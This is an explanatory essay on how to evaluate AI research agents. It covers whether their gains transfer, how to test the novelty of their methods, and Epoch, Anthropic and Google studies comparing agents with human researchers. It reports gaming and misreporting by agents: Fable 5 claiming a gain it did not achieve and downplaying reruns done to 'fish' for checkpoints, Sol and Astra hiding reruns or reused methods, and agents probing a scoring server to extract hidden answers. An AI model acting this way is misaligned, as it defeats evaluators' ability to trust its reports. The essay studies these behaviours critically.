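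A change in batch size that helps one training run may not help another. In the run of 126 experiments, halving the batch size gave the largest gain. Each experiment had only five minutes to train, and smaller batches let the model make more updates in that time. In one of the edits that Naihin and Fallah tested, cutting the batch to a quarter and changing several other settings raised the number of updates from 591 to 1,580. But according to a copy of the documentation for nanochat, Karpathy's training project, on the site Mintlify, doubling the batch size was the main change in a run that trained a 26-layer model and finished 5.2% sooner. The earlier batch size had come from tuning a 12-layer model.

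Short runs can also favour a method that learns quickly and then stops improving. Suppose a new method has a loss of 3.50 after five minutes, against 3.55 for the reference, but levels off at 3.30 while the reference goes on to reach 3.20. A search based on five-minute runs would keep the worse method. A commenter in the thread raised this objection, and another suggested fitting curves to the early results to estimate each method's final loss, and sometimes giving a discarded version more time.

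MLS-Bench gives mixed evidence about whether agents' improvements transfer. In each task, Lyu and colleagues marked one setting as unlike the others. Most models did worse there at first, but the gap had shrunk by the final submission. In a stricter test, they hid one of the three settings while using OpenEvolve or a form of further training to raise the score. Scores on the two visible settings held steady or rose, but scores on the hidden one fell because the extra search had fitted the programs to the visible settings.

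Agents also aren't yet good at planning such tests. On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues let agents replace two full-sized trial runs with experiments on smaller models, some with as few as 51 million parameters. A careful researcher would use these experiments to see whether an idea's benefit grows or shrinks with model size. Of the five models tested as agents, only GPT-5.4 did better when given this option, and it used little of the budget.

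### What a failed transfer leaves standing

A method that works only on small models is still useful to someone who runs small models. If the news classifier has to fit on a phone, its 0.9-point lead is real, and a failure at ten times the size doesn't matter. The failure does narrow the claim from "a better way to classify text" to "0.9 points better for a model of this size, with this much training", which is what the evaluator measured.

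The failure matters more when the small experiment was meant to stand in for a large one. Few people want a language model that has trained for five minutes, so autoresearch's short runs are useful mainly because they might help to train bigger models. A method that doesn't work on bigger models loses most of its value, even though its original score is correct. Gains often transfer only partly, as with the optimizers whose speed-up over AdamW shrank on larger models.

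One commenter in the autoresearch thread asked whether such gains are "industrialized overfitting" to a single combination of model, data and hardware. Another asked why autoresearch should have to generalise better than human research does. An evaluator can address both questions by running the same transfer tests on the human method, comparing it with the older method it was reported to beat. If the agent's method and the human method both lose their lead on larger models, the agent's result is as narrow as the published one, and the evaluator should report the same limits for both.

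## Deciding whether the method is new

The bird classifier's lead over the tuned reference was real, but most of it came from averaging parameters, which practitioners have done for years. No score could have revealed that. To decide whether a method is new, an evaluator has to find out where the idea came from, and "new" can mean three things:

| Meaning | How to test it | Where the test fails |
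|---|---|---|
| New to the agent: it worked the method out without having seen it | Use a method that appeared after the model's training data ends, cut off the internet, and read the logs for signs of memory | The model may know an earlier paper with nearly the same idea, or use a memory without naming it |
| New to the literature: nobody has published it | Search for what the method does, and ask specialists from more than one field | No search can prove that an earlier paper doesn't exist |
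| A new combination of known parts | Find an earlier source for each part, then measure whether the parts do more together than separately | Described in small enough steps, every method is a combination of known parts |

An agent that reinvents a known technique without having seen it has done research, although it adds nothing to the literature. Evaluators can't test for this ability with famous techniques, because every large language model's training data includes them. They need a method that is very recent or still unpublished. They can also question the model about the method before the test. The test is invalid if the model recites the details. Failing to recite them is only weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the method, since a model may be able to use something it partly memorized without being able to recite it.

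Searching the literature is hard mainly because the same idea goes by many names. Researchers have published versions of parameter averaging as Polyak averaging, stochastic weight averaging and checkpoint averaging, and a search for the agent's made-up name would miss all of them. Searching for a description of what the method does, without the agent's name for it, works better. Even then, an evaluator who finds nothing can report only "we found no earlier version", with a list of the places searched.

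When a method is a combination of parts, the ablation scores help the evaluator judge whether it is new. In the bird example, the tuned reference scores 81.5%. The program scores 81.6% with only the weighting, 81.9% with only the averaging and 82.0% with both. If the tuned reference stands in for the program with neither, the interaction is 82.0 − 81.9 − 81.6 + 81.5, which is zero, so combining the parts adds nothing beyond their separate gains. A large interaction would be more interesting, but the pairing could still be one that any engineer would have tried. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a part, because any method can be broken down into additions and multiplications. A sensible rule is to count anything that has its own name in the literature.

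### InnovationEval

Epoch AI published a direct test of the first meaning in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to match the improvement from a human paper that its model has never seen. The withheld method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique from January 2026.

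In the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts a task such as a programming problem and receives a single score, often just right or wrong. It can't start learning until one of its attempts succeeds. Attempts at a programming problem also produce error messages and failed test cases, but the score doesn't include them.

SDPO uses them. The model makes an attempt, and then the same model looks at the attempt again with the feedback in its prompt. At each position, it now assigns different probabilities to the next token. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these better-informed ones. In outline, for a task x, an attempt y and feedback f:

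loss = Σ D[ π(· | x, y₍before t₎), π(· | x, f, y₍before t₎) ]

The sum runs over the positions t in the attempt, π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a program crashed because an index was one too high. With the error message in its prompt, the model assigns a lower probability to the token for that index, and training teaches it to do the same without the message.

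Distillation is an old technique that trains one model to match another's probabilities, and it normally needs a stronger model as the teacher. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, the lack of such a teacher was the main obstacle to using distillation here, and the feedback lets the model act as its own teacher. So the human discovery that the agents had to match was largely a new combination of known parts.

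Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to each develop a novel post-training technique that scored better than a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, about 16 days on eight GPUs, and no internet access. Owen and Bye then worked out what share of SDPO's gain the agent had achieved.

Sol was the only one of the two to improve on the baseline. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60 (invented numbers), Sol's result would fall from 53.5 to 51.5. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

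Fable 5's technique gave no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up. Both Fable 5 and Sol had repeated nearly identical training runs, which produces a false gain when only the best run is counted (best-of-n bias). Their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol omitted its reruns from its write-up.

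The write-ups were no better on novelty. In them, the agent gave long explanations of mechanisms that had little effect and barely acknowledged existing work, even where its reasoning showed that it had started from that work. To find out where an idea came from, an evaluator should read the agent's notes before its paper.

### When the agent knows the answer

While Epoch was finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch tested those too, and ran Fable 5 again with the paper's text:

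| Agent | What it knew about SDPO | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing, as far as Epoch could tell | 15% of SDPO's gain at similar running time |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing, as far as Epoch could tell | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably had the paper in its training data | The highest score, from a partial reimplementation of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably had the paper in its training data | Tried SDPO, abandoned it after several failed experiments, and credited a change that contributed little |
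| Claude Fable 5, second experiment | Had the paper's text | Still below the original paper's score |

Astra had searched the starting code for the string "SDPO", but it did not mention SDPO when it described its method. Someone who read only the write-up could have thought the result was a rediscovery.

Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. ResearchGym's single runs with a hint suggested the same. But this makes the main result harder to interpret. If Fable 5 couldn't reach SDPO's score even when given the paper, an agent that had thought of SDPO unaided might also have fallen well short. The 15% therefore depends on both the quality of the idea and the quality of the engineering. One way to separate them is to calculate the gap closed using the informed run's score, instead of SDPO's own, as the upper anchor.

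If an agent with the paper's text achieved 60% of SDPO's gain and the same agent without it achieved 15%, it would have found a quarter of what it was able to build. (The 60% is invented.)

The main weakness of InnovationEval is that it uses only one target method. If agents could match one recent paper in four, they would still fail a single-paper test 75% of the time. They would fail on all ten papers in a ten-paper test only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so ten failures would be much stronger evidence that agents rarely match published methods. A single target also covers only one kind of research, and an agent that is poor at inventing post-training methods may be better at optimizers or data selection.

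The comparison also favors the human side, because Epoch chose a paper that had worked. Many researchers must have spent similar amounts of computing time on post-training ideas that didn't work. A human team given the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours might well have failed to match SDPO too. Without such a team as a control, the result shows only that the agents did worse than a successful paper, which is a higher standard than an average research project.

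A target like this is also useful only briefly. SDPO appeared in January, and models released that autumn seemed to know it, so each round needs a new paper. The models change quickly too. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 on Epoch's capability index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The October result applies to Sol and Fable 5 and may not hold for their successors.

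### Putting a number on novelty

InnovationEval leaves the judgement about originality to people who read the code and the transcripts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, tried to measure it. Their benchmark has 18 tasks, which they selected from 197 candidates in engineering contests, machine-learning competitions and classic optimisation problems. All of them have known solutions that somebody could still improve on. Each submission gets two scores. The performance gain is

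G(s) = V(s) − best V among the known solutions

where V(s) is the quality of solution s, or zero if it breaks the task's constraints. The novelty is

N(s) = C(s) × smallest D(s, h) over the known solutions h

where C(s) is 1 for a valid solution and 0 for an invalid one, and D(s, h) is the distance between the two methods. To find the distance, OpenAI's Codex summarises the core strategy of each solution, and a language-model agent then scores how different the summaries are. Taking the smallest distance is right in principle, because one close predecessor is enough to make a method old.

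Zhang and colleagues combine the two scores like this:

| | Close to a known method | Far from every known method |
|---|---|---|
| Much better than the best known | Performance innovation | Breakthrough innovation |
| About as good | No innovation | Conceptual innovation |
| Much worse | No innovation | Unsuccessful exploration |

Scoring novelty separately from performance keeps a strange method that barely works from passing for a discovery. It also gives credit to an original method that only equals the best known one, whereas ranking by performance alone would not credit it. In experiments mainly with DeepSeek-V3.1, some agents produced novel approaches, but these were too unreliable to improve results much, and the agents stayed well below the best human results. The models are old, so the scoring scheme is of more lasting interest than the ranking of agents.

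The weakness of a novelty score is that it depends on which known solutions the evaluator has collected. Suppose the bird classifier's evaluator has collected three earlier methods, and the judge puts the agent's program at distances of 70, 55 and 60 from them on a scale of 100. The novelty is the smallest distance, 55. If somebody then adds an older program that averages parameters, at a distance of 10, the novelty drops to 10 even though the agent's code hasn't changed. The score also doesn't measure what was new to the agent, because its model may have been trained on text describing a method that is missing from the collection.

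Distances like these could also help check whether agents do well by staying close to strong human methods. This is a natural suspicion in MLS-Bench, where the agents can read the human methods' code. In *JANUS*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a version of that benchmark, MLS-Bench-Lite, to test an agent that predicts how valuable an experiment will be before running it. JANUS ranks its proposals by the expected improvement, how much the result would help it decide what to try next, and the follow-up experiments it would make possible. Liu and colleagues report that it did significantly better than earlier research agents. But none of its ranking criteria favours a proposal for differing from published work, so careful imitation could satisfy them as well as invention could.

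To check whether agents succeed by imitating existing methods, an evaluator can measure how similar each submission is to the strongest baselines and see whether the more similar ones score higher. If the ten submissions most like the best human method averaged 45 points and the ten least like it averaged 20, imitation would be a likely source of the success. However, good solutions to the same problem may resemble each other even when neither was copied. If scores didn't rise with similarity, the submissions still might not be new, because the agents could be copying methods that aren't among the baselines.

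JANUS also records which earlier proposals each new one modifies, extends or combines. This record is good evidence of how a combination arose within a run, but it doesn't cover what the language model learned in training.

Changing what the agent can see is a stronger test than a correlation. In its earlier speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect found that agents struggled to come up with new ideas, and it suspected that they focused too much on existing submissions. It therefore withheld those submissions when it tested 18 models in runs of up to eight days. If an agent's scores collapse without the submissions, it was relying on other people's work, but if its scores hold and its ideas become more varied, the submissions were limiting its ideas.

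### What readers and reviewers found

In the largest comparison of agents' ideas with human ones, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues had 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories write 936 studies over 12 weeks. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers in the comparison introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies.

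Those percentages cover less than they seem to. As Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, explains, they come from one topic, continual learning, which means training a model on new material without losing what it learned before. (Maier gives the human figure as 90%.)

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
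| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, where reviewers look for novelty and for improvements over baselines. The agents' studies had not been selected this way. The agents also worked in a community that gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, and most of their studies diagnosed a problem without offering a solution. Such studies are worth publishing, but they count as nothing new in this table. The criterion is also broad, since a paper can meet it by proposing a new benchmark.

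A second comparison in the same study avoids the conference filter. Two Gemini models, which didn't know who had written what, rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale. The human papers led by only 0.39 points on novelty and 0.30 on significance, while the agents led by about two points on rigour. The agents look much better in this comparison, but the judges read only the text. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 text-only judge set-ups the researchers tried failed a simple check with scrambled words, which is a reason to doubt that such a judge can reliably measure a gap of 0.39.

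The difference in originality probably lies between these two results. Both favour the humans, and the agents' behaviour is consistent with this. When agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a general method or benchmark. Anyone who wants to use a language model to judge novelty should first test it on ideas whose history is known. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) announced a benchmark for this purpose, which the research institute Ai2 released in October.

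Specialists who have worked on the same question for months are better judges. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, led from Princeton, used such specialists as graders in what it calls shadow evaluations. The agents were given research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, and those papers' authors graded the results. The human answers weren't online or in any training data, so the agents couldn't have copied them.

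The two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, open web access and a $3,000 budget for model calls. One had to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other had to design a fault detector for a type of neural network, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account from *Nature*'s publisher. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

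The reviewers complained mainly about weak experiments, unsupported conclusions, shallow engagement with earlier work and prose that was hard to follow, rather than a lack of new ideas, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of two of the study's leaders, reports that some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers. It says the agents dropped those directions within the first day, based on poor or synthetic data, and never fundamentally changed course again. When the agents' own reviewing tools criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Each agent spent less than half of its budget.

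The study's co-authors disagree about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they settled on an early view and couldn't use criticism. If the agents have good ideas but throw them away, they might need only better rules for when to give up. An outside expert quoted by Huxiu similarly objected that tighter control software would solve part of the problem, and the Princeton group is still improving that software. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same ways with different software, so the failures aren't peculiar to one model.

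Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, were co-authors of the evaluation, and may have preferred their own approach. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges the risk of bias, including from the leaders' well-known scepticism about rapid self-improvement. A fairer design would mix the agents' papers with work by human newcomers to the same question and not tell the reviewers which was which.

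### The dispute over novelty

Suppose an agent's program beats a well-tuned reference, holds up on new data, and consists entirely of published techniques. Some researchers would call that progress and see no reason to ask where the techniques came from. Others would say the agent has done good engineering but shown little about its ability to do research.

People who care mainly about the result can argue that human researchers also build on existing methods. OpenAI ran a public contest called Parameter Golf and reproduced every record-breaking entry itself. *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that some of the strongest results came from careful tuning of existing components. SDPO combined two known ideas. If such work counts when people do it, it arguably should count when an agent does. Anthropic's weak-supervision agents also converged on published techniques, and this did not lower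 their score.

In a race to train an image classifier quickly, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post. METR classifies such changes as "shallow", meaning small modifications of an existing program without a new idea. But they removed 7 to 14% of the training, which lowers its cost even if the method isn't new.

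The opposing view is that a method shows research ability only if it is new to the agent and the agent can explain why it works. An agent that only recombines published techniques depends on people to keep publishing them. Its gains may also be tied to one model and one schedule, and without a correct explanation nobody knows where else the change will help.

An evaluator can test the agent's explanation by asking for a prediction. If the agent credits a gain to averaging out noise in the last steps of training, averaging should help more at a high learning rate, where there is more noise. The agent writes down this prediction before the evaluator runs the experiment. But explanation is a harsh requirement, and human research often fails it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, became standard, and most people would still count its invention as research even though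 other researchers later disputed its inventors' account of why it works.

Much of the disagreement is really about how far recipes can go. The leaders of the shadow evaluations accept that agents are quickly making AI systems more efficient, because efficiency is easy to measure. They don't expect this to lead to explosive progress, and they appeal to Amdahl's law, a formula for the effect of speeding up part of a job:

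overall speed-up = 1 / [ (1 − p) + p / s ]

Here p is the share of the work that becomes faster, and s is how many times as fast it becomes. If agents do half of all research work 100 times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.98 times as fast. If they can do 90% of it at that speed, research becomes 9.2 times as fast. So the argument depends on p, which nobody has measured well.

The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If searching for recipes takes almost no time, a laboratory can do far more of it and rely less on the parts that are still slow. This might achieve a lot, or the laboratory might run short of untried combinations. On MLS-Bench, gains soon levelled off with more search, which suggests some limit, but those results come from older models and a small group of tasks.

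On the evidence so far, agents are much better at finding recipes than at inventing methods. This supports the sceptics' description of what agents do, but not their claim that the recipes are unimportant.

### Which uses need novelty

An evaluator doesn't have to settle the dispute, because most uses of an evaluation need only one of the two views:

| Use | What the evaluator has to show | Does the origin of the idea matter? |
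|---|---|---|
| Choosing a program to run | It is better under the user's conditions | No |
| Deciding which work to give to agents | They complete that kind of task reliably | No |
| Setting safeguards against rapid self-improvement | How much agents speed up the building of better models | Recipes count in full, and new methods are a further warning |
| Forecasting whether agents could continue research without people | They find methods that are new to them, on several targets, and explain them correctly | Yes |
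| Publishing a method or giving credit for it | A search found no earlier version | Yes, in the literature |

Requiring originality is a hindrance when judging agents for everyday uses. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models. A manager can act on those figures without asking whether the agents' methods are new.

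An evaluator deciding on safeguards would be wrong to dismiss a gain because the technique was old, since a model can make its successor cheaper to train by copying ten published tricks. The evaluator could measure the combined effect of such gains by watching whether AI capabilities improve faster. But as METR (2026) points out in a July note on measuring agents at optimisation problems, it is then hard to separate the agents' contribution from that of people and computing power, and the evidence arrives only once a more capable model exists. Comparing agents' results with published methods can give an earlier signal, provided the evaluator counts gains from known techniques.

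Forecasts about AI doing research without people need results from many target papers, all judged by the stricter standard. An agent could rediscover one method through luck or memory, or fail on one, as with SDPO, because the paper is hard.

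## Three published claims judged from start to finish

Three 2026 studies, two from Anthropic and one from Google, report that agents outperformed human researchers or their published methods. An evaluator can judge each claim by the same steps, from choosing a reference to assessing novelty.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The 97% that Anthropic's agents scored on weak supervision comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study by Jiaxin Wen (not the Wen of the optimizer study), Qiu and colleagues. They wanted a strong model, with 4 billion parameters, to learn to pick the better of two chatbot replies. It could learn only from the labels of a weak model, with half a billion parameters, which often picks the wrong reply. The set-up imitates a future in which people have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

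The score is the performance gap recovered. As a made-up example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one, trained on correct answers, could reach 80%. A score of 0.23 then means 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached 0.23. One trains on all the weak model's labels, and another uses only those the weak model is confident about. A third relies on the strong model's own answers, and the fourth trains the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. The 0.23 is a better reference than most claimed wins have, because people tuned the published methods on the same models and data that the agents' methods used.

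The nine agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days and reached 0.97. They started with the researchers' code for the old methods. Their 800 combined hours cost about $18,000. The effort was far from equal, and nobody knows what the old methods would score after 800 hours of tuning by the same agents. The old methods would have to more than quadruple their score to catch up, which seems unlikely.

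Another difference is that the people tuned known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Wen and colleagues write that their agents outperform human researchers, but they measured only a win over four published methods. Two people with a week to develop something new might have scored well above 0.23.

People also helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without such directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score. That is just under 0.7, so the directions may have added about 0.3. Some of that difference could be luck, because each condition had one team of nine agents.

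The scoring is the weakest part of the study. The agents didn't have the correct test answers, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many different seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

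Agents also extracted hidden answers from the server. Every question has two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, leave the rest alone and see whether the score went up. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With any looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and did the same things.

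Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. The examples it gives are shortcuts on other data, so it is unclear whether the 0.97 still includes some lucky seeds. But lucky seeds can hardly explain most of the gain. In the invented example, the agents lead by almost 15 points of accuracy, far more than the overstatements caused by reused test sets in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

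Better evidence comes from two new tasks, in which the model has to decide whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data, adjusted their settings and changed nothing else:

| Agents' method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

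Anthropic says the 0.47 is double the human baseline. The second method depends heavily on the answers the strong model would give without any training, which are much worse for code. Reuse of the chat test doesn't easily explain the 0.94.

Wen and colleagues had kept mathematics and coding out of the search because agents found ways to solve both without the weak model. In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, and in coding, an agent could run the programs. A method developed on the chat data can't have been designed around those shortcuts.

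The last test was on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. These points are on that evaluation's scale, not the scale from 0 to 1. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes this as the winning method failing outside the laboratory, and Anthropic's announcement also calls the tested method the agents' most effective. But according to the technical post by Wen and colleagues, the tested method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the result doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do in production.

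The 0.78 method asks the strong model to choose between two replies, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies, and records how strongly it prefers one. It uses these preferences to estimate which of the weak model's labels are wrong, corrects them, trains the strong model and repeats the correction. On the production data, the preferences were too slight for the method to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect the cause was their prompt, which asked for a single-letter answer without letting the model reason first. That may be right, but they haven't tested it. They also draw the broader lesson that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which they were found.

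The cause of the gain is harder to judge. Wen and colleagues say that the agents usually ran extensive ablations and removed most of the useless parts, but they don't publish a breakdown of the 0.97. They do explain one method, which scored 0.93. It looks inside the strong model for a signal that separates true statements from false ones and uses that signal to decide which labels to trust. It then adjusts the model by trial and error and combines the predictions of 16 models trained with different seeds. Averaging 16 models often raises accuracy by itself, so an evaluator would also want to see the best old method averaged over 16 models.

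Most of these ingredients already have names in the literature, although Wen and colleagues called one of the agents' other methods alien. They report no literature search that would show whether the combinations are new.

Anthropic says the result is not a sign that AI models have become general-purpose alignment scientists, since it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score. Its main conclusion is that designing good evaluations may become a bigger obstacle than coming up with ideas. The agents' use of the scoring server supports that conclusion.

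### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covers many more problems. Agents trained small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

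Three to five public benchmarks measure each failure. The score is the geometric mean of the gap closed on each, with the untrained model and a perfect score as anchors. These are the best results that Chen and colleagues report:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 44 |
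| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | 60% | 170 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 162 |
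| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% | 221 |

The human ideas came from 28 researchers, who contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on the task. Chen and colleagues turned the ideas into code and trained models with three seeds per idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea.

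Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while an agent whose first attempt failed could find out why and try again. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. If seeds and scoring noise move a result by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high. The best of four equally good human ideas, each averaged over three seeds, would score about 2 points too high.

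The lack of revision matters more because the score is a geometric mean. If an idea closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its score is zero. An agent that sees the zero can repair the method, but a researcher who has handed in a written idea can't. A method also scores zero if the trained model does clearly worse on tests of general ability. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed that check and scored above zero. Some of those ideas may have needed only one small change to get a respectable score.

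The fairest test would compare the researchers' ideas with the agents' first ideas, before either side had any feedback. The timing of the agents' progress roughly indicates how that would turn out. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, and 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea had scored above zero. If they proposed about 150 methods at a steady pace over 48 hours, they had tried about 20 after 6.4 hours and 27 after 8.6. So their first ideas usually didn't beat the best human one, and much of their advantage came from experimenting. Their first ideas may still have been as good as a typical researcher's, since they had to beat the best of about four human ideas.

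Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents given a human idea could drop it after a fair trial, so the result may mean only that the starting point is unimportant after 48 hours of experiments.

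All the agents also began with a survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed that survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, but the drop suggests that the agents were relying on human researchers' papers.

The evidence that the methods work at all is much stronger than the evidence that they beat people. For each failure, Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark that the agents never saw or heard about. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten held-back benchmarks. They then had another AI model invent new scenarios and try to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

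All of these tests compare the agents' remedies with the untrained model, so they show that the agents found real remedies, but not that those remedies beat the researchers' ideas on new tests or larger models. Running the same tests on the researchers' ideas would show whether the agents' lead comes partly from fitting the benchmarks they could optimise for.

The remedies also seem to make models worse at following precise instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop lies within its margin of error, so every method passed the check on general ability. But if the methods had no effect on this skill and the runs were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,024, the same as ten heads in a row. The true chance is higher because the runs share the same test questions and some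 of the same models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can detect only a collapse in ability and doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

Because the earlier study had trouble with cheating, Chen and colleagues had a monitoring model read each method's code before training, and they never showed the agents a test example. After the runs, a search of all 1,601 records found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none is among the results they report.

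On novelty, the agents mostly did what the literature recommends. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, in which the model learns from its own answers that didn't give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers' ideas weren't obviously more novel than the agents'. A language-model judge gave them novelty scores of 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, and gave the agents' winning methods 39 and 42. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the judge rated as novel, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. This suggests that an agent can produce less familiar methods when told to, at least as a language model judges them. Novelty didn't guarantee quality, because the newer method did much better in the audit on power seeking but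 worse on sycophancy.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought that version to 65% on the audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. But the agent optimised the audit score directly, and Anthropic's released model had to meet many other requirements, so the close scores probably overstate how well the agent did.

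Chen and colleagues think their results support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents try far more methods than people could, and people refine the promising ones. The proposal is sensible even if the contest with the researchers was unfair, because an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150. Chen and colleagues are less careful in the study's summary, where they say that the researchers' methods underperform the agents' without mentioning that the researchers got no feedback.

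### ScientistTwo and 107 papers

The broadest of the three claims comes from Google. Nam and colleagues gave their system, ScientistTwo, 107 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and report that it beat the published method in 86 cases. For each paper, the system lists the method's limitations, proposes ideas and tests them on a small part of the benchmark. It then tests the promising ones on the full benchmark, runs ablations, and writes a paper that it revises after a simulated peer review. This takes two to three days and costs about $3,800 per paper.

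| Source of the papers | Methods beaten | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 33 of 38 | 7.0% | 13.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 4 of 5 | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| ICML 2026, spotlights only | 49 of 64 | not given | about 35%, calculated from the other rows |
| All | 86 of 107 | 7.7% | 25.2% |

An agent runs the human method on the small part of the benchmark, and a new idea has to beat that run to go further. The system then compares the idea's score on the full benchmark with the one in the original paper. The 86 wins are therefore mainly wins over reported scores, although the early comparison should filter out some ideas that win only because of newer software.

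The tuning was one-sided. ScientistTwo could test up to eight ideas per paper, spend two rounds improving the engineering of each, and refine the winner again after the ablations and the review. Nam and colleagues describe no comparable search for better settings for the human methods. The median gain was 7.7%, and tuning the human methods might cancel out a gain of that size in many cases.

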